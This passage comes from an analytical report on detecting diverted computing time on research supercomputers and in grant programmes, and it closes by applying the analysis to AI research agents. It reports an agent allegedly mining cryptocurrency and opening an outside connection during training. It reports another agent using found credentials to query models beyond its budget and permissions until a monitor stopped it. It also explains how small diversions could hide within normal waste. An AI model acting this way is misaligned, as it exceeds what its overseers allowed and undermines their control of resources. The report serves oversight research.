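SIREN applies fuzzy hashing to programs as people run them. Jakobsche and colleagues tested it on LUMI, a European supercomputer with about 200 active users a month, between December 2024 and March 2025. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs, which started 2.3 million processes (a process is one running copy of a program).

The trial was narrower than these totals suggest. One volunteer submitted 88% of the jobs and ran only standard system commands, such as those that create and delete files. Only about 9,000 processes, or 0.4%, ran programs from users' own folders, where unfamiliar software is most likely to be.

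The researchers could label nearly all of those programs from their file names and folders. The programs included two packages for simulating molecules, LAMMPS and GROMACS, and a climate program called icon. One user had run 175 different builds of icon, which would have looked like 175 unrelated files if compared by ordinary hashes.

The researchers took an unknown program whose file name revealed nothing, compared its fuzzy hashes with those of labelled programs, and found that it matched icon. One labelled copy of icon scored 100 on every measure, so an ordinary hash would probably have found it too. Fuzzy hashing also found weaker matches, including other builds of icon that scored 0 on their raw contents but 82 on their function names. These builds were recognisable only because SIREN compares several features.

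This is good evidence that the method can recognise scientific software under an uninformative name, but it does not show how much misuse the method would catch. The volunteers knew about the monitoring and had to switch it on for their own jobs, which someone mining cryptocurrency would be unlikely to do. Nobody planted improper jobs among the real ones, so the trial could not produce a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for misuse. Jakobsche and colleagues also say that the volunteers do not represent LUMI's users in general.

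### What centres do, and what monitoring costs

Routine use of these methods seems to lag well behind the research. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that none of the German centres it covers used machine learning to classify jobs in daily operation. Staff at many of them still looked through job data by hand to find faulty jobs.

The US standards institute NIST released its current guidance, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on 4 May 2026. It adapts 60 of NIST's general security controls to supercomputers. In the public draft from a year earlier, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) conclude that allowing only approved software may be impractical where researchers bring or write their own, because staff would have to keep updating the approved list. They recommend limiting the harm a user's program can do, for instance by running it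 without special privileges.

The draft gives compute nodes and data storage the lowest priority for detailed logging, behind the administrators' zone and the login nodes. This makes sense for stopping intruders, who could do the most damage with administrators' rights, but it is less helpful against misuse by ordinary users, whose programs run on the compute nodes. The draft has a more useful rule for administrators. It says they should run ordinary computing jobs from a separate account without full system rights, which would make a private project easier to trace.

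Clusters log less largely to protect performance. A parallel job can record the same event on many nodes, and the volume of logs can slow the machine. Fast scientific data transfers can also overwhelm ordinary network monitors, though Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original isn't slowed.

The other methods differ in how much they burden the machine. Copos and Peisert's sensor needs no software on the nodes. SIREN adds a little code to each program it observes and sends its records without waiting for confirmation, so a failure in the monitoring doesn't hold up the user's work. Without confirmation, some records go missing, which affected about 0.02% of jobs in the trial.

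Fuzzy hashing lets an operator compare programs without reading their contents, which Jakobsche and colleagues describe as a way to preserve privacy. But SIREN also records who ran a program, where the file was and which software libraries it used. On LUMI, the libraries were enough to confirm that icon was climate software. On a machine that companies or competing research groups share, such records could reveal what someone is working on before they publish it. *Half-Moon Cookie* describes a way to check files for similarity to a blocklist while protecting privacy. For one type of fuzzy hash, its improvements cut the response time from about 1,000 seconds to about five. A centre should at least tell users what it records and limit who can see those records.

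### Why a good test can still raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are improper. A test catches 99% of improper jobs and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. The operator can expect:

correct alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alarms are correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 250 hours to find 10 improper jobs. A false-alarm rate of 3%, roughly what Jakobsche and Ciorba's results imply for familiar software, would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

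In a laboratory dataset where 50,000 of the 100,000 jobs were improper, the same test would raise 49,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Gangwal and colleagues used equal numbers of mining and non-mining samples, and Shi and colleagues also balanced their data. Balanced data is sensible for training a classifier, but the resulting precision doesn't carry over to a cluster where misuse is rare.

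Copos and Peisert argue that their method is less prone to this problem than most, because it learns a small set of legitimate programs that seldom change. This may well lower the false-alarm rate, but the arithmetic still applies to the false alarms that remain, and the results for IS show that there can be many.

A second check can help a great deal if it uses different evidence. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones, the operator would have about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones left, few enough for staff to review. Shi and colleagues do this kind of check by contacting the suspected mining pool, but nothing comparable exists for an unapproved simulation.

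Counting alarms by user also helps. With the same test, someone who submits 500 mining jobs would trigger about 495 alarms, while an honest user with 500 jobs would trigger about five. In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread, because an unusual but legitimate program might trigger one every time its owner ran it. Staff can check such a program once and record it as known. Until they have checked, an alarm is a reason to look at a job or ask about it, but very weak evidence against the user.

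### The same program can serve different purposes

Even a perfect test would only identify which program a job is running. That is nearly enough to detect improper mining, because mining software is improper on almost any research cluster. The main exception would be a project that studies cryptocurrency, and its grant application should mention the software.

A simulation is much harder to judge. In the LUMI trial, more than one volunteer ran exactly the same GROMACS file. The file's hash is the same whether the user is studying the protein in the grant application, a different protein out of curiosity or a molecule for a paying company. The input files differ, and so does what the user agreed with the centre or promised to somebody else. Power and counter readings might change with the input, but they would not show who had approved it.

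AI training has the same problem. SIREN can list the Python packages a script uses and compare the script with earlier ones, which may show that a job trains a neural network. But a researcher can train an approved model and an unapproved one with the same script and different data.

Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest that an operator compare a program with three things: what the user or their group normally runs, what people normally run for that kind of allocation, and a list of software that nobody should run. The list is well suited to catching mining software. The other two comparisons can show that something has changed, but not why. Jakobsche and Ciorba write that a sudden switch to completely different programs indicates that the user has departed from the allocation's purpose, or even that someone has stolen their credentials. That claim is too strong, because the researcher may have found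 a better program for the work they promised to do.

To settle such a case, investigators have to examine the inputs, the results and the wording of the grant. This intrudes more on the user's privacy than checking a hash does, and it may still not be enough. If the grant says only "molecular simulation", it arguably covers both proteins.

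## Deciding how much freedom a computing grant should leave

A grant for "molecular simulation" lets its holder follow up an unexpected result without asking anyone, but also makes diversion hard to prove. The people who write grants must weigh these effects, and they face similar choices about quotas, deadlines, sharing and reports. Three programmes have made different choices. ACCESS serves university researchers in the United States, INCITE makes the largest awards on the US Energy Department's supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and DiRAC gives British physicists and astronomers time on machines at four universities.

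### How narrowly to state the purpose

A narrow purpose helps reviewers judge a request and gives an investigator something definite to compare with a user's jobs. *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee Facility Time Opportunity (RAC19)* (2026), guidance from Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, says a large DiRAC project must keep to a single scientific theme, though it can contain a few linked sub-projects. Applicants with unrelated themes should submit separate proposals, partly because reviewers can't examine a sprawling one properly.

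But research plans go out of date, and a grant that lists every simulation in advance may commit its holder to calculations that early results have made pointless. ACCESS leaves more freedom, at least for small projects, which need only an abstract.

Limiting a grant to a theme is a sensible compromise if the theme is specific enough, like "how membrane proteins fold", to exclude most other work on a cluster.

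### How much to give, and in what stages

A generous quota protects researchers from running out of computing time halfway through a study. It may also leave spare time that a holder can divert to other uses without neglecting the approved work.

Grants vary widely in size. At the large end, INCITE's *Call for Proposals* for 2027 gives an expected range of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per award on Frontier, and 2 million would occupy the whole machine for eight and a half days. DiRAC's much smaller "Seedcorn" grants give newcomers up to 100,000 core-hours, about 0.05% of what DiRAC expects to offer on its largest machine in a year. According to DiRAC's *Getting Access*, the application form takes around 15 minutes and a decision takes no more than a week.

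Careful review can find slack, but it takes a lot of staff time. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain should share out computing time, reports that operators of British research computers described reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. A Seedcorn grant is worth about £2,600 at the 2.6p per core-hour worked out earlier for a cluster like Bath's, which hardly justifies a long review.

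Releasing computing time in stages limits how much a holder can divert before anyone checks. ACCESS holds back half the credits until it receives a progress report, so at most 200,000 are at risk before then in the smallest kind of project. INCITE makes awards for up to three years but reviews each project annually. Both programs require an explanation of what happened, although the holder writes it. DiRAC divides its awards into quarters, which spreads the load on the machines but doesn't in itself require anyone to explain what happened in the previous quarter.

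Releasing computing time in stages can also hinder good research. A group may need most of its time in one burst, when a telescope delivers its data or a new program finally works. UKRI lets DiRAC applicants ask for an uneven schedule but doesn't guarantee they will get one.

### When a change of plan needs approval

ACCESS mostly accepts explanations afterwards. It tells its researchers that the final report should briefly describe significant deviations from the original plan. INCITE is stricter. Its *Proposal Renewal Instructions* ask holders to discuss significant changes of scope with the programme manager before they apply for another year. INCITE has declined some renewals, often because the scope had changed too much or the team had made too little progress (INCITE, 2024).

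Explaining a change afterwards is enough if a mistake would only waste some computing time, but prior approval is worth the delay if the change could do harm that a later report can't undo. OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement* (2024) requires companies that use Oak Ridge's machines to report any change of scope so that the laboratory can reconsider export controls. Work for a paying customer should also need prior approval. INCITE permits research whose results stay private, but under a separate agreement that recovers the full cost, so a grant holder who sells time from an ordinary grant can't claim there was no proper way to do such work.

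### What happens to unused time

Time that nobody uses is gone for good, so there is a strong case for taking it back early enough for other researchers to use. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, which covers INCITE projects at Argonne, the centre checks usage twice a year:

| Date | Share of grant used | Most the centre can remove from the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Under 15% | 15% |
| 1 May | Under 10% | 30% |
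| 1 September | Under 50% | 33% |
| 1 September | Under 33% | 50% |
| 1 September | Under 10% | 75% |

The Energy Department has introduced similar cuts for ALCC, another of its programmes, starting in November 2026. DiRAC has a simpler rule that holders can't carry unused time over to the next quarter.

Grant holders can keep their computing time by running jobs they don't need. Suppose a project at Argonne has a million node-hours and has used only 8% of them just before 1 May because its new program still has a fault. It could lose up to 30% of the remaining 920,000, or 276,000 node-hours. If the team first ran 70,000 node-hours of any jobs, it would reach 15% and lose nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers do this, but "use it or lose it" terms give them a reason to.

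Teams have less need to run filler jobs if they expect a fair hearing when they under-use their allocation. Argonne decides each case in discussion with the lead researcher. ALCC projects can request an exemption, according to ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*, and UKRI accepts technical problems, illness, bereavement and caring responsibilities as valid reasons for under-use.

### Who may share the time, and what they must report

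INCITE's lead researchers approve each user account on their projects and divide the computing time among their teams. ACCESS also lets lead researchers add students and colleagues, including people abroad, subject to US security restrictions. This makes sense because a centre can't easily judge who is useful to a project. But every extra user could divert computing time, and a busy professor may not notice.

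A tight rule on personal accounts hinders researchers much less than a tight rule on collaborators. ACCESS prohibits users from letting anyone else, or any automated process they did not start, use their accounts. If everyone complies, the centre can trace a job to one person and has less reason to suspend a whole research group the way the NSF-funded centres did.

Reporting rules differ more in their penalties than in their requirements. ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* requires INCITE projects to report every quarter. On EuroHPC machines, the lead researcher must send a final report within three months of the project's end, and IZUM's *EuroHPC Access* warns that missing this deadline may disqualify future proposals from anyone in the research group. This penalty gives colleagues a good reason to chase a late report, but it may also punish a student who had no part in the delay.

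Most of these reports cover scientific progress, so a grant holder who did the approved work and also diverted some computing time could still write a good one.

### Comparing requested and consumed time

The most detailed recent proposals for checking grants come from Zachariadis and colleagues. They interviewed seven British organisations, including DiRAC, between February and June 2026, and surveyed ten people who mostly run, support or fund research computing.

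They recommend that centres compare what users request with what they use, and keep a history for each account. A user who persistently asked for too much, or left a grant unused, would get somewhat lower priority or a smaller grant later. Centres would reward accurate forecasts. Penalties would be gradual and open to appeal, and newcomers would get a grace period because they can't yet estimate their needs.

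Some British centres already do part of this. DiRAC follows up when a small project uses less than 50% of its time or a large one less than 80%, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. Under UKRI's guidance, which gives no percentages, staff contact projects that have "significantly" under-used their time. If a project gives no valid reason for two quarters in a row, DiRAC refers it to the funding council.

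The proposal is based on interviews and a theoretical model. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated several scheduling rules, but not the penalties for inaccurate requests. They used American data because they couldn't obtain job records from any British centre on workable terms.

They want centres to distinguish between occupancy, the time a job reserves, and utilisation, the time it spends on useful computing:

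efficiency = utilisation ÷ occupancy

This would expose a job that reserves 100 nodes and leaves most of them idle. But if a centre measured utilisation by how busy the processors were, a cryptocurrency miner would score very well. A mining job that reserved 1,000 node-hours and kept the processors busy throughout would score 100%. A scientist hunting for a fault in a new program might reserve the same amount, keep the processors busy for 300 node-hours, and score 30%. Zachariadis and colleagues would pair the measure with at least one indicator of results. That should help against a user who only mines, but not against one who also does the approved research.

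### Why diverted time can pass every check

Take two researchers who each receive a million node-hours for a calendar year and need only 600,000 for the approved work. Both finish that work, at a steady pace. One spends the other 400,000 on a private project and the other leaves them unused. If a centre applied both Argonne's and DiRAC's rules, the results would be:

| Check | Diverts 40% | Leaves 40% unused |
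|---|---|---|
| Used by 1 May | 33%: no action | 20%: no action |
| Used by 1 September | 67%: no action | 40%: may lose up to 198,000 node-hours |
| Used each quarter | 100%: no action | 60%: review |
| Approved work | Finished | Finished |

Only the honest researcher attracts attention. These checks detect under-use, and diversion makes a grant look better used.

The usage records don't help much either. The published usage report for ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, lists how many jobs each project ran and how many units of time it was charged, used and allocated, but not what the jobs were for. In the last quarter of 2025, one project ran 657 jobs and used about 9,050 of its 28,980 units.

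Zachariadis and colleagues argue that without common records, Britain's centres cannot tell whether researchers use computing time for the grant's purpose. The records they propose cover resources, queues, accounts, and whether each job finished, but not what the job was for. These records would show more precisely how much time each project used, but not whether any of it was diverted.

A grantor could do better by comparing usage with the original plan. INCITE's specialists already examine test runs to see how efficiently an applicant's program runs. If a test shows that each simulation takes 2,000 node-hours and the plan includes 300 of them, the work should take about 600,000. A holder who has used a million should be able to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to failed runs or a simulation that had to be larger. This check needs no new monitoring, but someone who overstated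 the node-hours per simulation at the start could still get past it.

### Labelling each job with its project

A centre can also ask users what each job is for when they submit it. Physicists at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have built a simple way to do this on VISPA, a cluster with 13 computing nodes. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (Eich, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how users add a project name to the command that submits a job. The system stores the name with the job's record and adds up the energy used under each name. Adding a project name is voluntary, and jobs without one go into a single category.

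Eich and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to report the energy used for a publication, not to catch misuse. A centre could adapt the idea for large grants by requiring each job to carry a label from a short list, with one label for each sub-project and others for testing and exploration. These labels would be more specific than the grant's name, which is the same for every job run under it.

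If the researcher labeled jobs honestly, the labels would reveal the extra 400,000 node-hours, but the system would also accept false labels. A single wrong label proves very little, because people copy old scripts and forget to change them. A long series of false labels is much stronger evidence of intent than no labels at all, and staff could compare some of them with the programs that the jobs ran.

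### Staff who never needed a grant

Tighter grants would have prevented few of the known cases. Khoo, Berthaume, An, Blosser, McOwen and the three men at Sarov all got access through their work as staff or contractors, and Armbrust still had access from a former job. No committee had granted them computing time, so there was no grant to attach conditions to.

The Bitcoin miner at the two NSF-funded centres used time allocated to research projects. Neither centre allowed mining, so defining the grants' purpose more narrowly would not have helped. Allocating the time in smaller instalments might have limited the loss. It isn't known whether the Harvard miner held a grant.

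Rules attached to an account or a job can cover people whom grants don't. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* prohibits anyone from using the laboratory's computers for personal gain, though it tolerates incidental personal use. The University of Maine's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy* gives cryptocurrency mining as an example of prohibited use. An explicit ban makes it harder to claim ignorance, but B. at Sarov knew the rules and broke them anyway. Rules for administrators need to come with checks that the administrators can't easily switch off.

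Computing centres can give staff their own allocation for tests and maintenance. The Energy Department's centres could take it from the share of computing time, up to 10%, that their directors control and can use for the centres' own strategic work. If staff normally charge their tests to an account, a large program that isn't charged to anyone stands out.

The centre can then look for:

unexplained use = node-hours when a node was busy but the scheduler had given it no job

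VISPA has meters on the power supplies of 12 of its 13 nodes, and similar meters elsewhere could show when a node was busy, without relying on the scheduler. Some unexplained use will be ordinary maintenance, but 50 nodes busy every night for a month, with no jobs and no maintenance planned, need an explanation. The method misses a private program that shares a node with somebody else's job, and it works only if someone other than the administrator who ran the program checks the figures.

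An and Blosser each installed unapproved software on many machines. Requiring a second person to approve installations on that scale might have stopped both, though it would also slow urgent repairs. Closing employees' accounts on the day they leave would prevent misuse by former employees like Armbrust. Scientists would hardly notice most of these measures, because they restrict administrators rather than research.

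### What tighter rules would cost exploratory research

Tighter terms for grant holders are harder to justify, because they would mostly affect honest researchers. Management studies suggest that unapproved work can be valuable, and researchers may have to wait a long time for a grant to pursue a new idea. INCITE accepts proposals from April to June for access the following January, so somebody who has an idea in July has to wait for the next year's call and can't start for about 18 months. Anyone who has just missed the deadline for DiRAC's annual call faces a similar wait.

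Small grants fill part of this gap. ACCESS usually decides on small requests within two weeks, and the Energy Department's directors accept requests all year. But UKRI's category for very small projects excludes researchers who already belong to a DiRAC project. Those researchers can apply for Seedcorn time to test programs on a machine outside their grant, or for discretionary time if an idea is outstanding and can't wait. If their idea is interesting but doesn't meet that standard, they have no obvious way to get time for it quickly. They are also the people who could most easily run it on an existing grant without telling anyone.

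Opening small grants to these researchers would cost little. Zachariadis and colleagues propose a fast route for small and exploratory requests, which they estimate would cost about £30,000 a year. Centres would monitor usage data instead of reviewing these requests heavily beforehand.

A grantor could also let the holder of a large grant use a fixed share, perhaps 10%, for any unpaid scientific work. The holder would label those jobs and describe them in a paragraph of the next report. If the approved work needs the whole grant, the holder could use the share for that instead. A complete ban on exploration would be very hard to enforce, so it would probably only stop the researchers who chose to obey it from trying something new.

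## Applying the precedent to AI agents with research budgets

An AI research agent with a budget is in much the same position as someone with a computing grant. Two teams have published accounts of AI agents apparently using computing that nobody had approved. One agent reportedly mined cryptocurrency while a company was training it. The other reached AI models through an account outside its budget.

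### Mining during the training of ROME

ROME is an AI model that an Alibaba-affiliated team built to carry out programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's long technical report, describes the incident in a short passage. The team published the report in December 2025 and revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

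The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (called an episode), and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. To attempt its tasks, ROME had to run real commands, which it did in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything else.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included what looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs.

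The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to it. In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a connection that let an outside computer reach the server. The team also reported that GPUs meant for training had mined cryptocurrency. Neither activity was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

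The discovery resembles the one at the NSF-funded centre, where staff also noticed a strange connection and first suspected an intruder. But the team's account omits the amount of computing used, the duration and any proceeds, so nobody can compare the incident's size with that of the human cases.

### Doubts about what ROME did

*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the passage and received a lot of criticism. According to the post, the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task, but the team reported no such reasoning. The team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects", which could mean that the agent sought resources for a purpose, or only that the behaviour was a by-product of its tool use.

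One commenter questioned whether the agent was ROME. The passage is in the report's section on preparing training data, and larger models such as Claude had produced some of the examples ROME learned from. But the passage also refers to reinforcement learning, so the report is ambiguous on this point.

Another possibility is that an outsider was behind the mining. In *sfv's Shortform*, sfv wondered whether the model had tried to escape, but a reply suggested that the agent might instead have installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would be of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an attacker trying to get in. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports that CNCERT, China's cybersecurity watchdog, has warned about such attacks, in which malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into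 running mining software. If something similar happened to ROME, the case belongs with the break-ins of 2020 rather than with misuse by a trusted user.

The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions in March 2026, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong post later quoted a reply from the social network X and attributed it to Alibaba. The reply describes a model that was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server, but departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. According to the reply, monitoring caught the model immediately, and nothing outside its isolated sandbox was affected.

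That is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the agent connected to an outside address, used real GPUs and set off alerts over several runs before anyone knew the cause. The reply might describe a different episode, but if it describes the same one, the report is more convincing, because its authors had the logs and had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. A company answering bad press has a reason to play down an incident, as the Sarov centre did.

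Other evidence adds little. A commenter reported that AI-detection software had flagged the passage, but researchers can use AI to write about real events. The entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), summarises press coverage and does not independently confirm the case.

The report is fairly good evidence that an agent's actions led to mining traffic. It is poor evidence about why.

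### How RSIGym controls a research budget

The second incident is smaller but much better documented. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents do machine-learning research on a budget, usually $500 a run. In most runs, the agent's task is to improve a smaller AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks.

The agent works in an environment that has no GPUs. To do anything expensive, it has to ask one of five services, which train models, run the model under study, give access to more advanced models, test results and provide general computing. Each request goes through the same steps:

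1. The agent sends the request with a digital key that is valid only for its own run.
2. The service asks a separate authorisation service whether the key permits the request and whether any budget is left.
3. If so, the service does the work and reports the cost.
4. The authorisation service deducts the cost and adds it to an itemised ledger.

The agent can see its balance at any time. Once the budget runs out, the agent can't start any more work that costs money, and the system stops any training still in progress. Researchers can also narrow the agent's permissions by withdrawing a whole service, fixing individual training settings or listing which advanced models it may consult.

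These controls are tighter than those on most clusters, where nobody approves jobs one by one. The services also keep their own copies of the training data and test logs, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports.

### The run that Meng and colleagues stopped

One agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, still found a way around the budget. Meng and colleagues paid for the agent's own reasoning through a separate account, whose credentials were available in its working environment. Opus 5 found them shortly after starting. It sent test requests to about 14 AI models and checked its balance before and after. The balance didn't change, because the charges went to the other account.

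The requests violated the agent's permissions as well as its budget, because the only advanced model the agent was allowed to consult was Opus 5 itself. A second AI agent, which monitored each run live, reported the requests to the researchers, who stopped the run. By then 15 requests had succeeded, costing about $0.06. Meng and colleagues excluded the run from their results.

The ledger covers only what passes through the five services, so it could not have revealed this. The monitoring agent noticed it by reading what Opus 5 was doing.

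Opus 5 does not seem to have been short of money either. It had only just started, and in its five completed runs under the same conditions it spent 76% of the total budget. The extra models might have helped it improve its score, but it's unclear from the published account what it planned to do with them.

Meng and colleagues report 41 runs. The stopped run was apparently a 42nd, which makes one known case in 42, or one in 14 if only runs by Opus 5 count. If the 42 runs were independent, a single case would be consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to about 13%. The 41 submitted systems all passed audits of their training data, their origin and the agent's behaviour, which is some evidence that the other runs were clean. But in one of those runs, an agent without internet access tried to send test traffic through its own sandbox, where it could have recorded the requests. Network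 restrictions blocked the attempt.

Opus 5 used resources outside its grant, possibly for the approved purpose, so the incident is not diversion in the usual sense. The nearest human equivalent is a researcher who finishes an approved project on a colleague's account. The mining attributed to ROME is much closer to diversion, if the agent itself was responsible.

### How much computing honest agents waste

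Misuse has to be distinguishable from the agents' ordinary behaviour, which can be very wasteful. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models a set of research questions and measured how they used simulated GPUs. When an agent started a training run, the system replayed the timing and results of a real run recorded earlier. The researchers therefore knew in advance the answer to each question and how much work it required.

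Over 148 runs, 52% of the GPU time went toward work needed for the answer and 22% toward unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%.

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine methods for training a language model. Within half an hour, the results showed that eight of them could not meet the stated criteria, so a careful engineer would have stopped those eight then and finished in 4 hours. Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end. It reached the right answer, but took 19 hours and used about $520 of GPU time. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so a manager who looked only at that figure would have thought the project efficient.

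These percentages don't show how much agents waste in general, since Pakhomov and colleagues tried 28 realistic designs and kept nine tasks partly because agents wasted time on them even with simple help. Human researchers waste computing too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jeon and colleagues of a company cluster, where successful jobs spent an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest training error.

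The spending in a real research campaign looks better. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and asked them to improve a small language model. In 104 hours, the agents brought it to about the level of the version its developer had trained for public use. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which the agents' reasoning made up only 9%.

| Use of the GPUs | Share of the 3,315 GPU-hours available |
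|---|---|
| Training | 54% |
| Evaluation | 22% |
| Generating training examples | 17% |
| No job | 7% |

Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available time, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of it, a difference of roughly 600 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues attribute about 245 of those hours to slow starts and to GPUs sitting idle until the longest answer in a batch was finished. The published accounts don't itemise the rest, but it is not evidence of misuse, since training programs often pause to load data or wait for one another.

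No one can neatly sort Athanor's work into needed and unneeded, either. The agents raised the model's score to about 60 for $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. They also trained two alternative versions of the model and dropped both. In open-ended research, some of this spending is needed to find out what works.

### How a small diversion could disappear

Suppose an agent has 1,000 GPU-hours and uses them in the proportions that Pakhomov and colleagues found. It diverts 20 GPU-hours, or 2%, either by filling idle time or by dropping some work the answer didn't need:

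| GPU-hours | No diversion | Diverts idle time | Replaces unneeded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed work | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| Unneeded work | 220 | 220 | 200 |
| Idle | 260 | 240 | 260 |
| Diverted | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of time busy | 74% | 76% | 74% |

In every case, the agent finishes the needed work and stays within its budget. The GPUs look slightly better used if the agent fills idle time, and their share of busy time doesn't change if it replaces unneeded work.

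Comparing the total with other runs wouldn't help much either. Three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 on one ComputeWise task did the same 16 training jobs and all reached supported answers, but the GPU time they held ranged from 6.9 to 14.7 GPU-hours. Diverting 2% of the longest run's GPU time would have taken about 0.3 GPU-hours, far less than the difference between two honest runs.

At Athanor's price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, 20 GPU-hours cost about $70, which hardly matters if it happens once. If 500 agents each did it, the total would be 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $35,000, and each account would still look normal.

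Larger diversions are easier to notice, but they could still be mistaken for honest waste. An agent that diverted 260 GPU-hours could fill all of its idle GPU time. Such constant use should look odd for a research project, but one honest agent in ComputeWise kept its GPUs 98% busy while doing mostly unneeded work.

Agents have less room to divert computing time when less of it is wasted. Pakhomov and colleagues had agents write a plan before they ran anything, stating the purpose of each job and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. A separate program then started and stopped the jobs. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time. The method was meant to save money, but it would also make a job outside the plan stand out. An agent could still describe a private training run as a repeat of an experiment, since honest agents also run many unnecessary repeats.

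### Comparing AI agents with human insiders

Like the human miners, the agents in both incidents had legitimate access. ROME had to run code on Alibaba's servers to learn, and Opus 5 had a valid key and a budget. But an employee at Sarov could attach a modem, whereas an agent can use only what people or other software put within its reach. Narrow permissions should therefore work better on agents than on staff, if the people who set them know everything the agent can reach. Meng and colleagues checked every call to their own services but still left a usable account in the agent's environment.

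An agent that studies machine learning also has a plausible explanation for almost any training job. A chemist would struggle to explain training a language model with a grant for simulating proteins, but many AI research agents are supposed to train models. Even cryptocurrency mining can have an innocent explanation. The reply attributed to Alibaba, that the model was simulating a miner for a security task, resembles the NSF user's claim that he was running tests.

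An agent's explanation may be easier to check than a person's. A researcher under suspicion can backdate a plan. In Athanor, the environment records each request before acting on it and saves the full text of every session. Investigators can read what the agent wrote before anyone questioned it, although that text may not fully explain why the model acted as it did.

The comparison is weakest on motive. The human miners could spend what they earned, but an agent has no living expenses, and the ROME team did not report who would have received any coins. Axios points out that cryptocurrency gives AI agents a way to hold and exchange money, so an agent could in principle use it to buy more computing. But an agent under pressure to score well has a simpler reason to take resources, since they might help with the task. If that is the usual motive, agents may take extra computing for approved work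 more often than they mine, and auditors looking for private gain would miss it.

Outside connections were the most informative signal in the human mining cases, and they apparently exposed ROME too. They are much less useful for detecting an agent that wants more computing for its own experiments. Opus 5 contacted outside models, but it needed that kind of connection for its own reasoning anyway. An agent that trains an unapproved model on GPUs it already has may not need an outside connection. Blocking network access would still stop most mining, and it would have kept Opus 5 from reaching the other models.

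Khoo risked prison and the NSF user lost access to federal funding, but neither penalty exists for an agent. Meng and colleagues could stop the run, and the ROME team tightened its restrictions and created training examples in which agents avoided unsafe actions. Retraining can change every future copy of a model, but it may teach the model to avoid only the kinds of misuse in the examples. It is also unclear whether fear of punishment did much to restrain the human miners. The threat of legal action can still influence the companies that run the agents.

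There is also a large difference in speed. The longest research sessions by Claude models in RSIGym averaged about seven and a half hours. At the 5% weekly chance of detection assumed earlier for human miners:

chance of detection during a 7.5-hour run = 1 − 0.95^(7.5/168) ≈ 0.2%

Monitoring that finds most human miners within a few months would almost never catch such a run in progress. Meng and colleagues caught theirs because their monitor read the agent's actions in real time.

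The number of attempts also matters. The ROME team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and the team trained the model on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. An agent that did something improper in one attempt in 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a million attempts.

Agents can also share discoveries quickly. The four agents in Athanor could read each other's files from the start, but they fetched no trained models from one another until hour 15.8, when the researchers told them that the result would count for the team. The first fetch came 56 seconds later. One agent had also found a better training method, and all four were using it within six hours of its first use. The researchers wanted this sharing, but a way around a budget could spread just as fast and could outlast a session. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*,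 Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself.

Copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, so misuse in one run is correlated with misuse in others. This makes widespread misuse more likely than it would be among unrelated people making separate decisions. The similarity also helps investigators, because once they find the behaviour in one copy, they know what to look for in the rest.

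Records on agents are usually far better than those on human users, but they still have gaps. Athanor keeps the ancestry of every model, the version history of the agents' files and the results of every evaluation. It does not preserve large files stored on the machines' local disks. After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues tried to check 108 datasets behind the final model for test questions. They could scan only 61 in full, because 30 had been lost with the local disks and 17 exceeded the scan's limits. The researchers knew roughly what the missing files contained, and nothing suggests misuse, but even a team that set out to record everything could not inspect all the data later.

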